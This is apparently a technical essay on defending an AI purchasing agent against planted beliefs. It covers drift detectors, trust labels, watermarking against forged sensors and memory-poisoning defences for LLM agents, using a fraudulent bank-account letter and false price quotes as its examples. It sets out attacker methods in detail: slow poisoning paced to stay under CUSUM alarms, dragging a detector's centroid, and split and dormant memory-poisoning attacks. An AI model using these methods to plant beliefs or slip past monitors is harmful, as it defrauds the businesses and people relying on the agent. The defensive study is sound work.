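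The zeros are less surprising because the rule blocks attacks by design under the conditions tested. Every attack in the comparison came through a channel that the monitor had correctly labelled as untrusted, and no attacker could get two trusted sources to confirm a false value. Louck also had a computer check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system and found no violation, but that check too assumes the labels are correct.

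Labels can be wrong. A monitor that checks only the channel would label the user as the source of the pre-filled links that Microsoft found. A trusted tool that an attacker has taken over would also get the wrong label. Requiring two independent confirmations limits the damage from one such tool, but only if the register and the bank get their data from different places.

The design also doesn't stop untrusted notes from influencing what the agent tells people, so a planted review could affect its advice on which supplier to choose. Because labels only spread towards less trust, an agent that summarises a lot of email and web pages will end up with many notes it can't act on without asking someone.

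### Trusting the words or the origin

Content is most useful for catching honest mistakes. Two employees might send messages through the same internal channel, one writing "the bank confirmed the new account today" and the other "I think they changed banks". The messages' origin gives the agent no reason to prefer either, but their wording does. In Singh's scenarios, considering the wording raised accuracy from 67 to 100 percent. Content can also reveal a clumsy attack, such as a letter that misspells the supplier's name.

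Screening stored items for signs of an attack works much less well against someone who writes carefully. Louck had language models score the items and tried different blocking thresholds. When the filter let every legitimate action through, it also let through 26 percent of the laundered attacks. The filter stopped all the attacks only when it blocked every action. Changing the threshold couldn't solve this, because the laundered items looked as harmless as the legitimate ones.

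Origin is strongest here because the attacker can't change it by rewriting the text. It is also quick to check. Louck's monitor took about a millionth of a second per decision, compared with about two seconds for a language model that reads the content. But origin can't distinguish between senders who use the same channel. If a genuine supplier and a fraudster each send a letter, both letters have the origin "letter from outside".

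Taking the minimum of the two, with the floor at the neutral point, uses each for what it does best. Origin sets the most a claim can count for, and content can reduce it. For beliefs that are easy to correct, such as whether a supplier delivers on time, a designer can give moderately trusted channels some weight and accept an occasional error. For account numbers, the letter should count for nothing however convincing it is, and the agent should change the record only after sources the fraudster can't write to confirm the change.

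## Catching changes planted slowly

An attacker can move an agent's price estimate in small steps. Real prices drift, so the agent has to keep updating what it considers a normal price, and each update can turn the latest planted price into the new normal. An attacker can't plant a false account number gradually, because any change to the number makes it stop matching the record.

### A baseline that follows the attacker

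CUSUM subtracts half a standard deviation from each quote's distance above the old mean, then adds the result to a running total. A planted bias of that size, which lifts the average quote from 100 to 105, therefore adds nothing to the total on average. Suppose the agent re-estimates this baseline mean every Friday from that week's 50 quotes and restarts the total. If the seller raises the average quote by another 5 each week, the baseline is 105 after one update, 110 after two and 120 after four.

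Steps of that size are still risky for the seller, because a total with no downward trend reaches 6.9 through chance variation alone after about 65 quotes. Smaller steps are safer. The table gives approximate figures for a threshold of 6.9, assuming the quotes keep their usual scatter.

| Planted rise per week | Chance of an alarm in one week | Weeks until the baseline is 110 | Chance of an alarm on the way |
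|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 2 | 76% |
| 2.5 | 9% | 4 | 31% |
| 1 | 2% | 10 | 16% |
| None | 0.6% | – | 6% in ten weeks |

With the upper threshold of 9.2, a seller that adds 2.5 a week has about a 6 percent chance of setting off the alarm before the baseline reaches 110. Its four feeds show about 106 in the first week and 125 in the fourth. A detector that still used 100 as its baseline would catch quotes like the fourth week's within two mornings.

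### How far an attacker can drag a detector

Network security researchers met this problem early because their detectors learn what normal traffic looks like from traffic that outsiders can send. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates ways to poison a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in a network's traffic and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. It also presents a defence.

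*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how much effort an attacker needs to shift a detector gradually. The detector keeps the average of past observations, called the centroid. It rejects any new observation further from the centroid than a fixed radius and adds the rest to the average. The attacker therefore plants each observation just inside the radius, which pulls the centroid a little in the chosen direction and lets the next observation be planted slightly further out.

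The effort needed to shift the average depends on how much history it covers. If the detector keeps every observation, each planted one moves the average less than the one before, and the effort grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov showed that if the detector keeps a fixed number of recent observations, the effort grows only in proportion to the distance. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts quotes within 20 of its estimate, starts with 300 honest quotes, and then receives only planted ones.

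| Shift in the estimate | Planted quotes needed if the average covers 300 quotes | Planted quotes needed if it covers all quotes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 195 |
| 40 | 600 | about 1,900 |
| 100 | 1,500 | about 44,000 |

Keeping every quote also slows the agent's response to real changes. After 300 mornings at 100, an average of all quotes would take another 300 mornings at 110 to reach 105.

Kloft and Laskov confirmed the proportional growth on real web traffic. In the earlier version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), the test used one example from each of 20 classes of network attack. To get an example accepted as normal, the attacker had to replace between 0 and 35 percent of the initial training points.

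An attacker who controls only part of the data faces resistance from the rest. Kloft and Laskov proved that limiting the attacker's share, or the number of honest observations that the detector wrongly rejects, can put a strict upper bound on how far the centroid moves. In the price example, a seller with a share ε of the quotes always plants them 20 above the current estimate. If the agent accepted every honest quote, the two pulls would balance when the estimate was off by

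20 · ε / (1 − ε),

which is 5 for two captured feeds and about 13 for four.

The filter makes this worse, because it starts to reject low honest quotes as the estimate rises. With two captured feeds, the estimate settles about 8 too high instead of 5. With three or more, it never settles, because the filter now treats the honest quotes that could lower it as outliers. With four, the estimate passes 110 in about 50 mornings.

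A rise in rejected quotes is also a warning. In a steady market, the filter rejects about one honest quote in twenty, but by the time the estimate reaches 107, it rejects one in ten. An agent that tracks rejections for each feed, and stops updating when several feeds each have a tenth of their quotes rejected, would halt the attack at that point. It would also stop updating during a real rise that reached some suppliers before others.

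### Changes that window comparisons miss

Many detectors compare a window of recent data with an earlier reference window. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) worked out exactly which changes such a comparison can't find, even with unlimited data in each window. Which changes a detector misses depends on how it chooses its windows, not on the statistic it uses to compare them.

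- Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length miss any pattern that repeats once per window. If the price alternates between five mornings at 100 and five at 110, every ten-morning window contains the same mixture.
- A fixed reference window misses a repeating pattern whose overall mixture equals that of the reference.
- A growing reference window misses changes that happen while the detector is collecting its first reference, if the data then settle at the average mixture of that period.

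Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 observations, with a recent window of 100 and 500 runs for each setting. They recorded the smallest p-value in each run, which should be close to zero if the detector finds the change. With two sliding windows, the detector missed the repeating pattern, and the middle 80 percent of these values lay between 0.27 and 0.39. With a fixed reference of 150 observations, it found the same pattern every time, because 150 isn't a whole number of cycles. Nearly all the other results also matched the theory.

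With unlimited data, two sliding windows would detect even the slowest steady rise, so a slow attack succeeds by staying within random variation. Using several window lengths together leaves an attacker fewer undetectable patterns, because the combination misses only the changes that every detector misses. A designer can also choose a window length that ignores an expected cycle. On pressure readings from a water network, one-day windows flagged every weekend, while one-week windows ignored the weekly cycle and mainly flagged the leak.

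### Attacks on malware drift detectors

Malware classifiers become less accurate as software changes, so some security companies add a drift detector that picks out unfamiliar files for a person to inspect. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attackers who must evade both. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malicious file harmless and the detector does not rank it among the 500 most unfamiliar files.

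The experiments used one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. Each result is an average over 30 runs. The Windows collection had 22,306 files for the first training and 6,212 later files to screen. The attacker knew a tenth of the training files and built substitute models from them. For Windows files, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 measured features, since other changes might break the program.

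Bigger changes worked better against the classifier alone. Yang and colleagues report that the smallest permitted change disguised 78 percent of the Windows malware and the largest disguised all of it. But when the attacker also had to evade a detector called CADE, success could fall as the changes grew. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of its class, and a heavily altered file lies far from everything in the training data. Poisoning the training data could backfire in the same way. As the attacker added more harmless files carrying the hidden trigger, CADE learned to tell them apart by moving them away from the centre, which made them look unfamiliar.

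A second detector, Transcendent, measures a file's distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, so a heavily altered file that lies far on the harmless side can look typical. The purchasing agent should therefore measure how far a price is from the expected price, not only whether it is within a limit. The study doesn't show how CADE would handle slow poisoning, because all the poisoned files entered in a single retraining.

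### Remedies and what they cost when prices really drift

The agent can run a second CUSUM with a frozen reference, which is the last price somebody confirmed (100 in this example). When the seller adds 2.5 a week, this detector almost certainly raises the alarm by the end of the third week. At 1 a week, it usually does so by the end of the fifth. A real rise at the same speed sets it off just as soon, so staff must confirm a new reference each time the market has moved by about 5. If oil costs 100 in summer and 110 in winter, the agent needs a reference for each season. Staff must also check that the reference isn't itself a planted price, because a false reference does more harm when it is frozen than when it keeps moving.

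The agent can look for change over several time scales, comparing this week with last week, the last four weeks with the four before, and so on. Longer windows contain less noise and give a slow rise more time to add up. The table shows a steady rise of 1 a week.

| Windows compared | Standard deviation of the difference from noise | Difference caused by the rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
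| Four weeks | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Twelve weeks | 0.6 | 12 | 21 |

With an alarm at three standard deviations, the twelve-week comparison would miss only rises slower than about 7.5 a year. But it needs 24 weeks of data, and by then a price rising by 1 a week has gone up by 24, so the four-week comparison is the useful one here. Each extra comparison also adds false alarms, and none of them can distinguish a real slow rise from a planted one.

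The designer can cap the estimate's total movement at 5 from the last confirmed price until someone checks it. The seller then gains at most 5 a case between checks, however many small steps it takes. The cap has to apply to the total distance, because a limit of 2.5 on each weekly update wouldn't stop the seller. If the real price rises by 1 a week, the agent needs a check every five weeks, or about ten a year, which costs $200 at the earlier price of $20 each. A sudden real rise to 110 causes more trouble, because the estimate stays at 105 and the agent refuses fair offers until the check is done.

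**Trusted anchor data.** The agent can mix in data that it knows to be clean. In Hu and Duan's experiments, the method iCaRL did this with only five or ten stored clean images per class. But old anchors keep the agent from fully learning a real change. If a fifth of its data is stored quotes from when oil cost 100, its estimate after a real rise to 110 stops at 108. Fresh anchors avoid this but take effort to collect. The average of 16 verified quotes has a standard deviation of 2.5, so a gap of 5 between it and the feeds is fairly good evidence of a problem. Collecting those quotes at one a morning takes just over three weeks.

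### Task-to-task verification

Hu and Duan designed a defence for a model that trains on one dataset, or task, after another. A large update to the model is ambiguous. The new task may be poisoned, or it may be clean and correcting damage from earlier poisoned tasks. Their *task-to-task verification* removes this ambiguity by combining the last two updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. If w_t is the model after task t, the score is

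d_t = ‖D¹(w_t − w_{t−1}) − D²(w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})‖,

where the matrices D¹ and D² depend on the two tasks' data and on how strongly the model resists change.

For a model with a single weight, such as a running price estimate, the score is simply the difference between the latest two observations. If this morning's average is 112 and yesterday's was 101, the score is 11, regardless of the agent's earlier estimate.

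The practical version of the defence flags any score above 2.5 times the mean of the previous five scores. The score doesn't show which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the defence discards both and restores the model from before them. Hu and Duan shuffled 50,000 images, divided them into 100 tasks of 500, and poisoned 10 tasks at random. In one experiment, they added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described an image. The score peaked at every attack, the defence caught all ten, and the final accuracy was close to that of a model nobody had attacked. The defence also caught all ten attacks in a second experiment, which used a network trained from scratch.

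Shuffling ensured that the clean tasks all came from the same distribution, and the theory makes the same assumption, with one set of true weights that never changes. In the proof, the model in effect averages all tasks equally, so it responds slowly to real change, as the centroid detector does with unlimited memory. The general threshold in the proof is also very loose. For 100 mornings and a 5 percent chance of any false alarm, it is a jump of 200 in the oil price. Assuming normally distributed noise would lower it to about 16.

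We calculate that the practical version would flag a genuine overnight rise from 100 to 110 roughly 60 percent of the time, because the usual score is about 3.6, which puts the alarm level at about 9. When it does, it discards the last morning at 100 and the first at 110. It then lacks the two earlier states it needs for a score, so it accepts the next morning unchecked. After that, each morning at 110 is consistent with the one before, and the agent learns the new price with little delay.

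The defence treats a planted rise that lasts in the same way, reacting when the attack starts and then learning the false price. A seller that adds 2.5 a week changes the average by only 0.5 a morning, which is too small to distinguish from noise in the score. Task-to-task verification therefore defends against brief, large attacks, and slow ones need the other remedies.

Hu and Duan describe a milder rollback in the experiments, one that discards only the latest task. If the agent then compared each new morning with the last accepted one, a large real change would keep setting off the alarm. With a fixed threshold, the agent might never learn the new price.

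### Following real change and attack at different speeds

*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to track legitimate change and attacks separately. The system watches a group of AI agents that send each other messages, some of which may be malicious. Normal behaviour changes as the agents get new tools, and attackers change their methods to get past the defence. The system measures two kinds of drift. One signal compares the latest messages with past attacks and past normal traffic, and the other measures how far the meaning of the latest messages has moved from the normal traffic of the last 20 rounds. The system updates its attack detectors ten times as fast as its picture of normal behaviour.

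The test ran for 100 rounds. Nothing changed in the first 30. In the next 40, a new attack variant appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour drifted. In the last 30, unfamiliar kinds of attack appeared. The table shows how often attacks hidden in messages succeeded on one set of common-sense questions.

| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed defence at the start | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
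| The same defence, updated at one speed | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% |

OpenEvoShield detected 62 percent of the unfamiliar attacks, compared with 19 percent for the defence updated at one speed. It wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of harmless agents in the first phase and 4.8 percent in the last. When Zhang and colleagues set the two speeds equal, the false alarm rate in the middle phase rose from 4.2 to 7.2 percent.

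The two drift signals can't separate normal change from an attack on their own. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, harmless agents got new tools in the same round that another agent began flooding the shared memory. The attack signal rose to 0.31 and the normal signal to 0.34. A scoring model did distinguish the agents, giving the harmless ones a normality score of 0.87 and the attacker 0.19. Zhang and colleagues had trained this model on 2,000 examples labelled normal or attack. The attack detectors also learn from a reward that uses the correct answer for each round.

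At its base rate, the average that defines normal behaviour moves about 1 percent of the way to a new normal in 100 rounds, so it works almost like a frozen reference. Yet removing the module that maintains it tripled false alarms in the last phase, to 14.5 percent, probably mostly because the module also contains the scoring model.

To copy this design, the purchasing agent would have to learn soon after each morning which quotes were false. It could then follow the market and reject the seller, but that information is hard to get. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know how the detector works. Such an attacker could gradually shift the slow average by planting messages that the scoring model rates as normal.

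### Limiting the loss when the cause stays unknown

When the agent can't tell whether a change is real, it can still limit the harm from a wrong belief. The theory of bandit problems provides guarantees of such limits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the one it picked. Its *regret* is how much more it loses than a learner that always picked the option that was truly best at each step.

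Suppose the agent orders from one of two suppliers each morning, and one charges 100 a case and the other 110. An attacker can alter the prices the agent sees, with a total budget C that is reduced each morning by the largest alteration made. If the attacker raises the lower price by 5 and lowers the higher one by 5, both suppliers appear to charge 105. The budget covers C/5 such mornings, during which the agent can't tell which supplier is cheaper. Whatever method the agent uses, there is one assignment of the two prices for which it picks the more expensive supplier at least half the time on average. It then overpays by 10 on an average of at least C/10 mornings, so its expected regret is at least C.

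An upper limit follows from algorithms that make no assumption about why results change. One standard algorithm, Exp3.S, has a regret of order √(K · N · T), apart from logarithmic factors, for K options over T rounds. Here N is the number of periods in which a single option stays best, and the designer has to estimate it in advance. The algorithm measures its regret on the results it sees. False results can make its own choices look better than they were, and the best choices look worse, by at most C each. The true regret is therefore at most of order

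√(K · N · T) + 2C,

with the first term multiplied by the largest possible loss in a round. Only real changes count towards N. The agent gets this guarantee without ever deciding which changes were real, and no method could reduce the attacker's part of it below C.

The guarantee is weak over short periods. With two suppliers and one decision each morning for a year, the first term is almost as large as the largest possible loss, and the guarantee becomes useful only over many more decisions. It also doesn't protect the bank account, where C is the whole stolen payment. A seller that shifts the average price by 10 every morning adds 10 to C each time, so the loss the guarantee permits keeps growing until the agent gets information from outside the feeds.

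## Checking a change, adopting it in stages and undoing it

When the agent can't tell from its feeds whether a change is real, it has to ask someone the attacker can't impersonate, or do something and see what happens. Both take time or money, so the agent should use them mainly for changes it already suspects.

### Calling the supplier back

Suppose staff check a letter about a new bank account by calling the supplier on the number already on file. The earlier estimate of when such a call is worth $20 assumed that it always gives the right answer, but real calls sometimes don't. The person who answers may not have heard about a genuine change, a busy clerk may say yes without checking, or a fraudster may have redirected the supplier's calls.

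Let the call confirm 95 percent of genuine changes and 2 percent of false ones. The prior odds of 2 to 1 that the notice is genuine then become

2 × 0.95 / 0.02 = 95 to 1.

The agent needs odds of 250 to 1 that the change is genuine before it risks $50,000, so one confirmation isn't enough. A call that fails to confirm the change isn't conclusive either. Calls fail to confirm 5 percent of genuine changes and 98 percent of false ones, which puts the odds at about 10 to 1 in favour of fraud. The agent should keep the notice on hold while staff investigate.

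A second check with the same error rates would raise the odds to about 4,500 to 1 if its errors were independent of the first check's. But they may not be independent. For example, if a fraudster is answering the supplier's phone, a second call to the same number will confirm the change again. If q is the share of false notices that pass the second check after passing the first, the odds after two confirmations are 95 × 0.95/q. These odds exceed 250 to 1 only if q is below 36 percent, and if q is 50 percent they reach only 180 to 1. The second check should therefore use a different method, such as asking the bank whether the account belongs to the supplier.

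For a chain with 100 suppliers, the second check saves far more than it costs. About ten genuine and five false notices arrive each year. With one call per notice, a false one gets through every ten years, which costs $5,000 a year on average. A second, independent check at $20 cuts that loss to about $100 a year, while the checks and the extra delays to genuine changes cost less than $300 a year.

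### Small trials

The agent can also send a small payment to the new account. It picks a random amount between 1 and 100 cents, and staff use the old contact details to ask the supplier how much arrived. The supplier's clerk has to check the account to answer, because a guess has only a one in a hundred chance of being right. The test doesn't help if the fraudster answers the phone, since the fraudster can see the payment too. A successful payment alone doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier, because a fraudster's account also accepts money.

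For the oil price, the trial is a small order. In the earlier example, the feeds could raise the odds that the rise to 110 was real rather than planted to at most 10 to 1, and a large order needed 20 to 1. Suppose the agent offers an unconnected wholesaler 102 a case for a few cases. If the market is at 110, the wholesaler refuses 95 percent of the time. If it is still at 100, the wholesaler refuses only 20 percent of the time, perhaps because stock is short. Starting from 10 to 1, a refusal raises the odds to 10 × 0.95/0.20, about 48 to 1, which justifies the large order. An acceptance lowers them to 5 to 8, so the rise is more likely planted than real, and the agent has bought some oil at a fair price.

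If an agent always asks the same wholesaler, the seller behind the false quotes has time to influence the answer, so the agent should choose a wholesaler at random.

### Private signals that a forged reading can't follow

Control engineers have a mathematical version of this idea for machines whose sensor readings may be faked. The computer worm Stuxnet faked them when it destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recounts that the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop during each attack, so operators in the control room saw nothing wrong.

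Their defence, dynamic watermarking, adds small random signals to the controller's actions and keeps their values secret. Honest readings respond to those signals, and forged ones don't. Suppose the purchasing agent also keeps a storage tank filled, and someone has hijacked the tank's level sensor. In the simplest model,

x[t+1] = a · x[t] + b · u[t] + w[t+1],

where x is the true level, u is the amount the agent pumps in, and w is random variation in how much the kitchens use, measured from its average. For a tank, a and b are both 1.

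If the sensor has the agent's rule for choosing u, it can produce reports without measuring the real tank. It generates its own random variation, puts it into the same equation and reports the result, z. Nothing in the reports looks wrong, because the generated variation could have been the real one.

The agent therefore pumps in g[t] + e[t], where g is the amount its rule prescribes and e is a secret random amount with an average of zero. It then runs two tests on the reported levels:

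average of (z[t+1] − a·z[t] − b·g[t] − b·e[t])² = σ_w²

average of (z[t+1] − a·z[t] − b·g[t])² = σ_w² + b²σ_e²

Here σ_w² and σ_e² are the variances of the kitchens' use and of the secret amounts, e. In the first test, the agent subtracts the secret amounts from the readings, so only ordinary variation should remain. In the second, it leaves them in, so the readings should also include their variance. Forged readings don't respond to e, so subtracting e adds variance to them. A forger could offset this and pass the first test by inventing less variation than the kitchens produce, but the total variance in the second test would then be too low.

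Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that a sensor that passes both tests in the long run can add only a distortion whose average square is zero. To add more and still pass the first test, the sensor would have to cancel part of the real variation. But it measures only the sum of that variation and the secret amounts, so it can't cancel one without disturbing the other, and the second test would detect the disturbance. The result holds even if all the sensors are dishonest and cooperate.

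The method requires a pump that follows its commands, secret amounts that stay hidden from the sensor, and accurate knowledge of how the system behaves. When a is between −1 and 1, past distortions fade, and the reported level stays close to the true one. A tank has a = 1, so past distortions don't fade, and distortions too small to detect could add up, so someone should still measure the tank by hand now and then.

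Larger secret amounts make detection faster but make the tank harder to keep at the right level. If the kitchens' use and the secret amounts both have a standard deviation of 10 litres, a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 detects the forger who ignores the tank after about 14 deliveries. Halving the secret amounts raises this to about 55.

Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, reduce this drawback by adding the signal only when there is some reason to suspect an attack. They found that under practical conditions the best policy has two thresholds on the probability of an attack. The controller starts adding the signal at the lower threshold and declares an attack at the upper one. The lower threshold mainly determines how often the signal runs when nothing is wrong, and the upper one determines the detection delay and the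 false alarms. A perfect forgery produces no evidence while the signal is off, but the prior chance of an attack accumulates with each step, so the controller eventually starts the signal.

*DynaMark* (2025), a system for machine tools, uses a learning algorithm to vary the signal's strength over time, which also makes the signal harder for an attacker to learn. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the method to camera-based controllers.

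Watermarking suits readings that the agent's own actions affect, such as stock levels and deliveries. The test payment with a random amount is a simple version of it. Watermarking can't protect the price feeds, because a restaurant chain's orders are too small to affect honest quotes.

### From quarantine to full adoption

During these checks, the new value stays in quarantine, stored with its source and date. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for groups of agents. Each belief would carry a record of its evidence, and a gate would limit or reject updates that have little evidence but exploit a weakness in the recipient. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) describes several systems, including MemTX, which blocks irreversible actions while the beliefs behind them are unconfirmed.

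The loss rule from the section on thresholds limits how much the agent should risk at each stage. If a late payment costs $200, the agent should risk at most the current odds times $200 on the new account.

| Evidence | Odds that the change is genuine | What the agent may send to the new account |
|---|---|---|
| The letter alone | 2 to 1 | A test payment of at most a dollar |
| One confirming call | 95 to 1 | Up to $19,000 in total |
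| A second, independent confirmation | About 4,500 to 1 | All normal payments |

The rule would allow $400 on the letter alone. But if fraudsters learned that any letter earns them $400, more of them would write, and the odds would no longer be 2 to 1. The limit in the second row has to apply to the total paid before someone would notice a fraud. Otherwise, a fraudster could collect $19,000 on each of several invoices.

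Small payments can also provide evidence. If the supplier's next statement, sent from its usual address, lists a small invoice as paid, the money reached the supplier. The agent should wait for that statement before it raises the limit, because its own payment record shows only that it sent the money.

During the check, the agent keeps the old account on record and keeps ordering from the supplier. It tells the supplier about the check using the old contact details. If an invoice falls due before the check is finished and the new account isn't yet cleared for that amount, the agent can pay into the old one. At worst, the bank returns the money and the payment is late.

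When the agent suspects that the oil price has risen, it postpones large orders, buys only what the kitchens need that week and accepts any offer at or below $100 a case. It then uses the new price of $110 for small orders only. At 20 cases a day, a false rise would cost at most $200 a day. Once this trial has confirmed the new price, the agent uses it for large orders too.

After the agent fully adopts a new value, it keeps the old one, with the dates when it applied and the reason for the change. If the new value turns out to be planted, staff can restore the old one at once. If oil returns to 100 every summer, the agent doesn't have to relearn that price.

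### How well automatic memory defences work

Staff can confirm 15 account changes a year by phone, but they can't call about every note an agent writes. For the rest, several groups have built automatic checks that try to keep planted records out of memory or stop the agent from using them.

**Trust scores.** In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker, an ordinary user, told the agent that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. The defence gave each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based on a language model's assessment and several rule-based checks.

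The results depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which kept planted entries out but left the memory useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were planted. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the harmless and planted entries had the same score. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking such redirections against a reference database that can't be altered. For an account number, that means the outside confirmation described above.

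Having honest records already in memory helped more. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 62 percent with an empty memory to 7 percent with six honest records. It rose to 38 percent when the attacker sent more messages and the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied AI office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. One attack was an email claiming that a colleague had a new address. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents stored 98 percent of the planted messages, and about 60 percent of the attacks later changed what the agent did. A language model asked to look for malicious instructions detected 85 percent of the messages phrased as commands but only 6 percent of those phrased as polite statements of fact.

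Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness for storing a memory and an optional screen for retrieving one. At the middle level, a language model scores each candidate, and a formula then rejects it if the risk is 0.6 or more, where

risk = type × (1 − origin).

Type is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a plain fact. Origin runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. If the account number in the fraudster's letter counts as contact details, its risk is at most 0.1 even from an unknown source, so the formula lets it through. A separate usefulness requirement wouldn't stop it, because paying the supplier requires an account number. The formula guards against planted instructions, but a false fact can do just as much harm.

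At the strictest level, a model scores the content on whether it could change the agent's behaviour and rejects anything that scores badly. A second model then checks whether the first was manipulated. Combined with the retrieval screen, this cut attack success to below 12 percent on three models and to 20 percent on the fourth, a small Llama model. On a simulated working week that included changed deadlines, answer quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models. However, the attackers didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

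In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a trusted server signs every record that arrives through the normal route, and the agent ignores unsigned records. This stopped every attack that wrote directly to the database, but not attacks by ordinary users, whose records are also signed.

To limit those, the agent retrieves the 20 most relevant records and answers the question five times, each time using a random sample of five records. A judge model labels the answers by meaning, and the most common label wins. If one of the 20 records is planted, each sample has a 25 percent chance of including it. The planted record can win a majority only if it appears in at least three of the five samples, so its chance of doing so is at most 10.4 percent. This upper bound rises to 40 percent with two planted records and 68 percent with three.

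In 450 trials with one planted record, the attack succeeded 8 percent of the time, compared with over 90 percent without the defence. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90 to 85 percent, and each question took ten model calls instead of one. Counting identical wordings instead of meanings would have made the defence ineffective, because the planted answers were all worded alike while the genuine ones varied. The test scenarios specified both the correct answer and the attacker's. A deployed agent would have neither, so its judge's task would be harder.

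The guarantee applies to any lone record, true or false. A genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks is also one record among 20, so it appears in a majority of the samples only 10.4 percent of the time. Sampling therefore suits general background knowledge. Once staff have confirmed an account number, it belongs in a separate table that the agent reads directly.

**A check that examines each record as it arrives can't detect harm that appears only later.** *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,227 test cases covering three kinds of attack. A direct attack plants one false record. A split attack spreads the falsehood over several records that look harmless separately, such as "the supplier has two accounts", "the second one clears faster" and, later, the number of the second account. A dormant attack plants a record that matters only in certain circumstances, such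 as a different account for invoices above $10,000. The table shows how often each attack changed the agent's answer, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check at writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
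| Combination of several methods | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

The consistency check nearly eliminates direct attacks but leaves about a quarter of the others. Favouring reliable sources helps against split attacks, probably because it often keeps the agent from retrieving all the pieces together. The last column comes from runs with no planted record. It doesn't show whether a consistency check would also reject a true update for contradicting what the agent already believes.

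Gao and colleagues also removed planted records that had already changed an answer. After that, 89 to 96 percent of the answers became correct, depending on the kind of attack. An agent can therefore recover well from a planted record if someone finds and removes it.

### Tracing and undoing a bad record

Deleting the fraudster's letter does not remove what the agent derived from it, such as a note about the new account, a changed entry in the account table and a record of a successful payment. Staff can find these only if the agent has recorded where each one came from, which is called its provenance or *lineage*.

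When staff discover the fraud, they mark the letter as false and follow the links forward to everything derived from it. A record with independent support stays. If the letter repeated the supplier's correct street address, the signed contract still supports that address. The agent rebuilds the remaining records in order, starting with those closest to the letter, and restores the old account number. It also lists every payment that relied on the letter. Correcting the agent's memory doesn't reverse those payments, so staff have to contact the bank.

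Restoring a backup from before the letter arrived would be simpler, but it would also erase every true update since then. Using the backup makes sense when the lineage is incomplete. Recording lineage is difficult because the system has to decide what counts as a source. If the agent had the letter in its input while writing about something else, a cautious system links the two, and undoing one letter may then mean rebuilding much of the memory. A less cautious system may miss a note that the letter influenced.

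An agent could avoid much of this by storing fewer conclusions and rereading the original documents each time. Chu compared storing conclusions with rereading in October 2026, using intensive-care records and two small language models with about 7 billion parameters. After the agent had read a patient's documents, Chu withdrew one as misfiled or replaced one with a corrected version, then asked for the patient's medication list. The study included no planted evidence, so it shows how well repair works once the agent knows which document is wrong.

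None of the 288 medication lists written after a document had been withdrawn included the drug that only that document had supported, whichever method was used. Repairing just the affected records took a fifth to a tenth of the tokens needed to rebuild the whole memory. But counting the first reading, the repair and every later use, memory took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the documents, because the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the short records they came from.

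For records of about 10,000 tokens, memory became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models had cut some of their notes short. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task was always cheapest.

Replacement was harder. When Chu doubled the strength of one prescription, both models gave the new value for all 13 patients if they reread the documents. With a repaired memory, one gave it for 9 patients and the other for 8. In every failure, the repair had put the new value in the model's input, but the model left that prescription out of its answer. Rereading also led the models to omit other drugs more often, and the difference in complete success between the two methods was too small to be statistically reliable.

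Chu also tried marking the affected records as invalid without rebuilding them, and the prescription disappeared from the list for every patient. An agent that quarantined a supplier's account this way would have no account to pay, which is another reason to keep the old value available.

These results favour having the purchasing agent reread the relevant documents when they are few and short. Before each payment, it can reread the confirmed account record instead of relying on a summary. For long histories, such as years of delivery notes, it can use memory with lineage.

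### When a defence learns too broad a rule

Some agents also learn security rules from the attacks they experience. After a fraud, the purchasing agent should learn that an incoming message is not a reason to change an account number. It might instead learn never to change account numbers, which would stop the next fraud but also the ten genuine changes a year.

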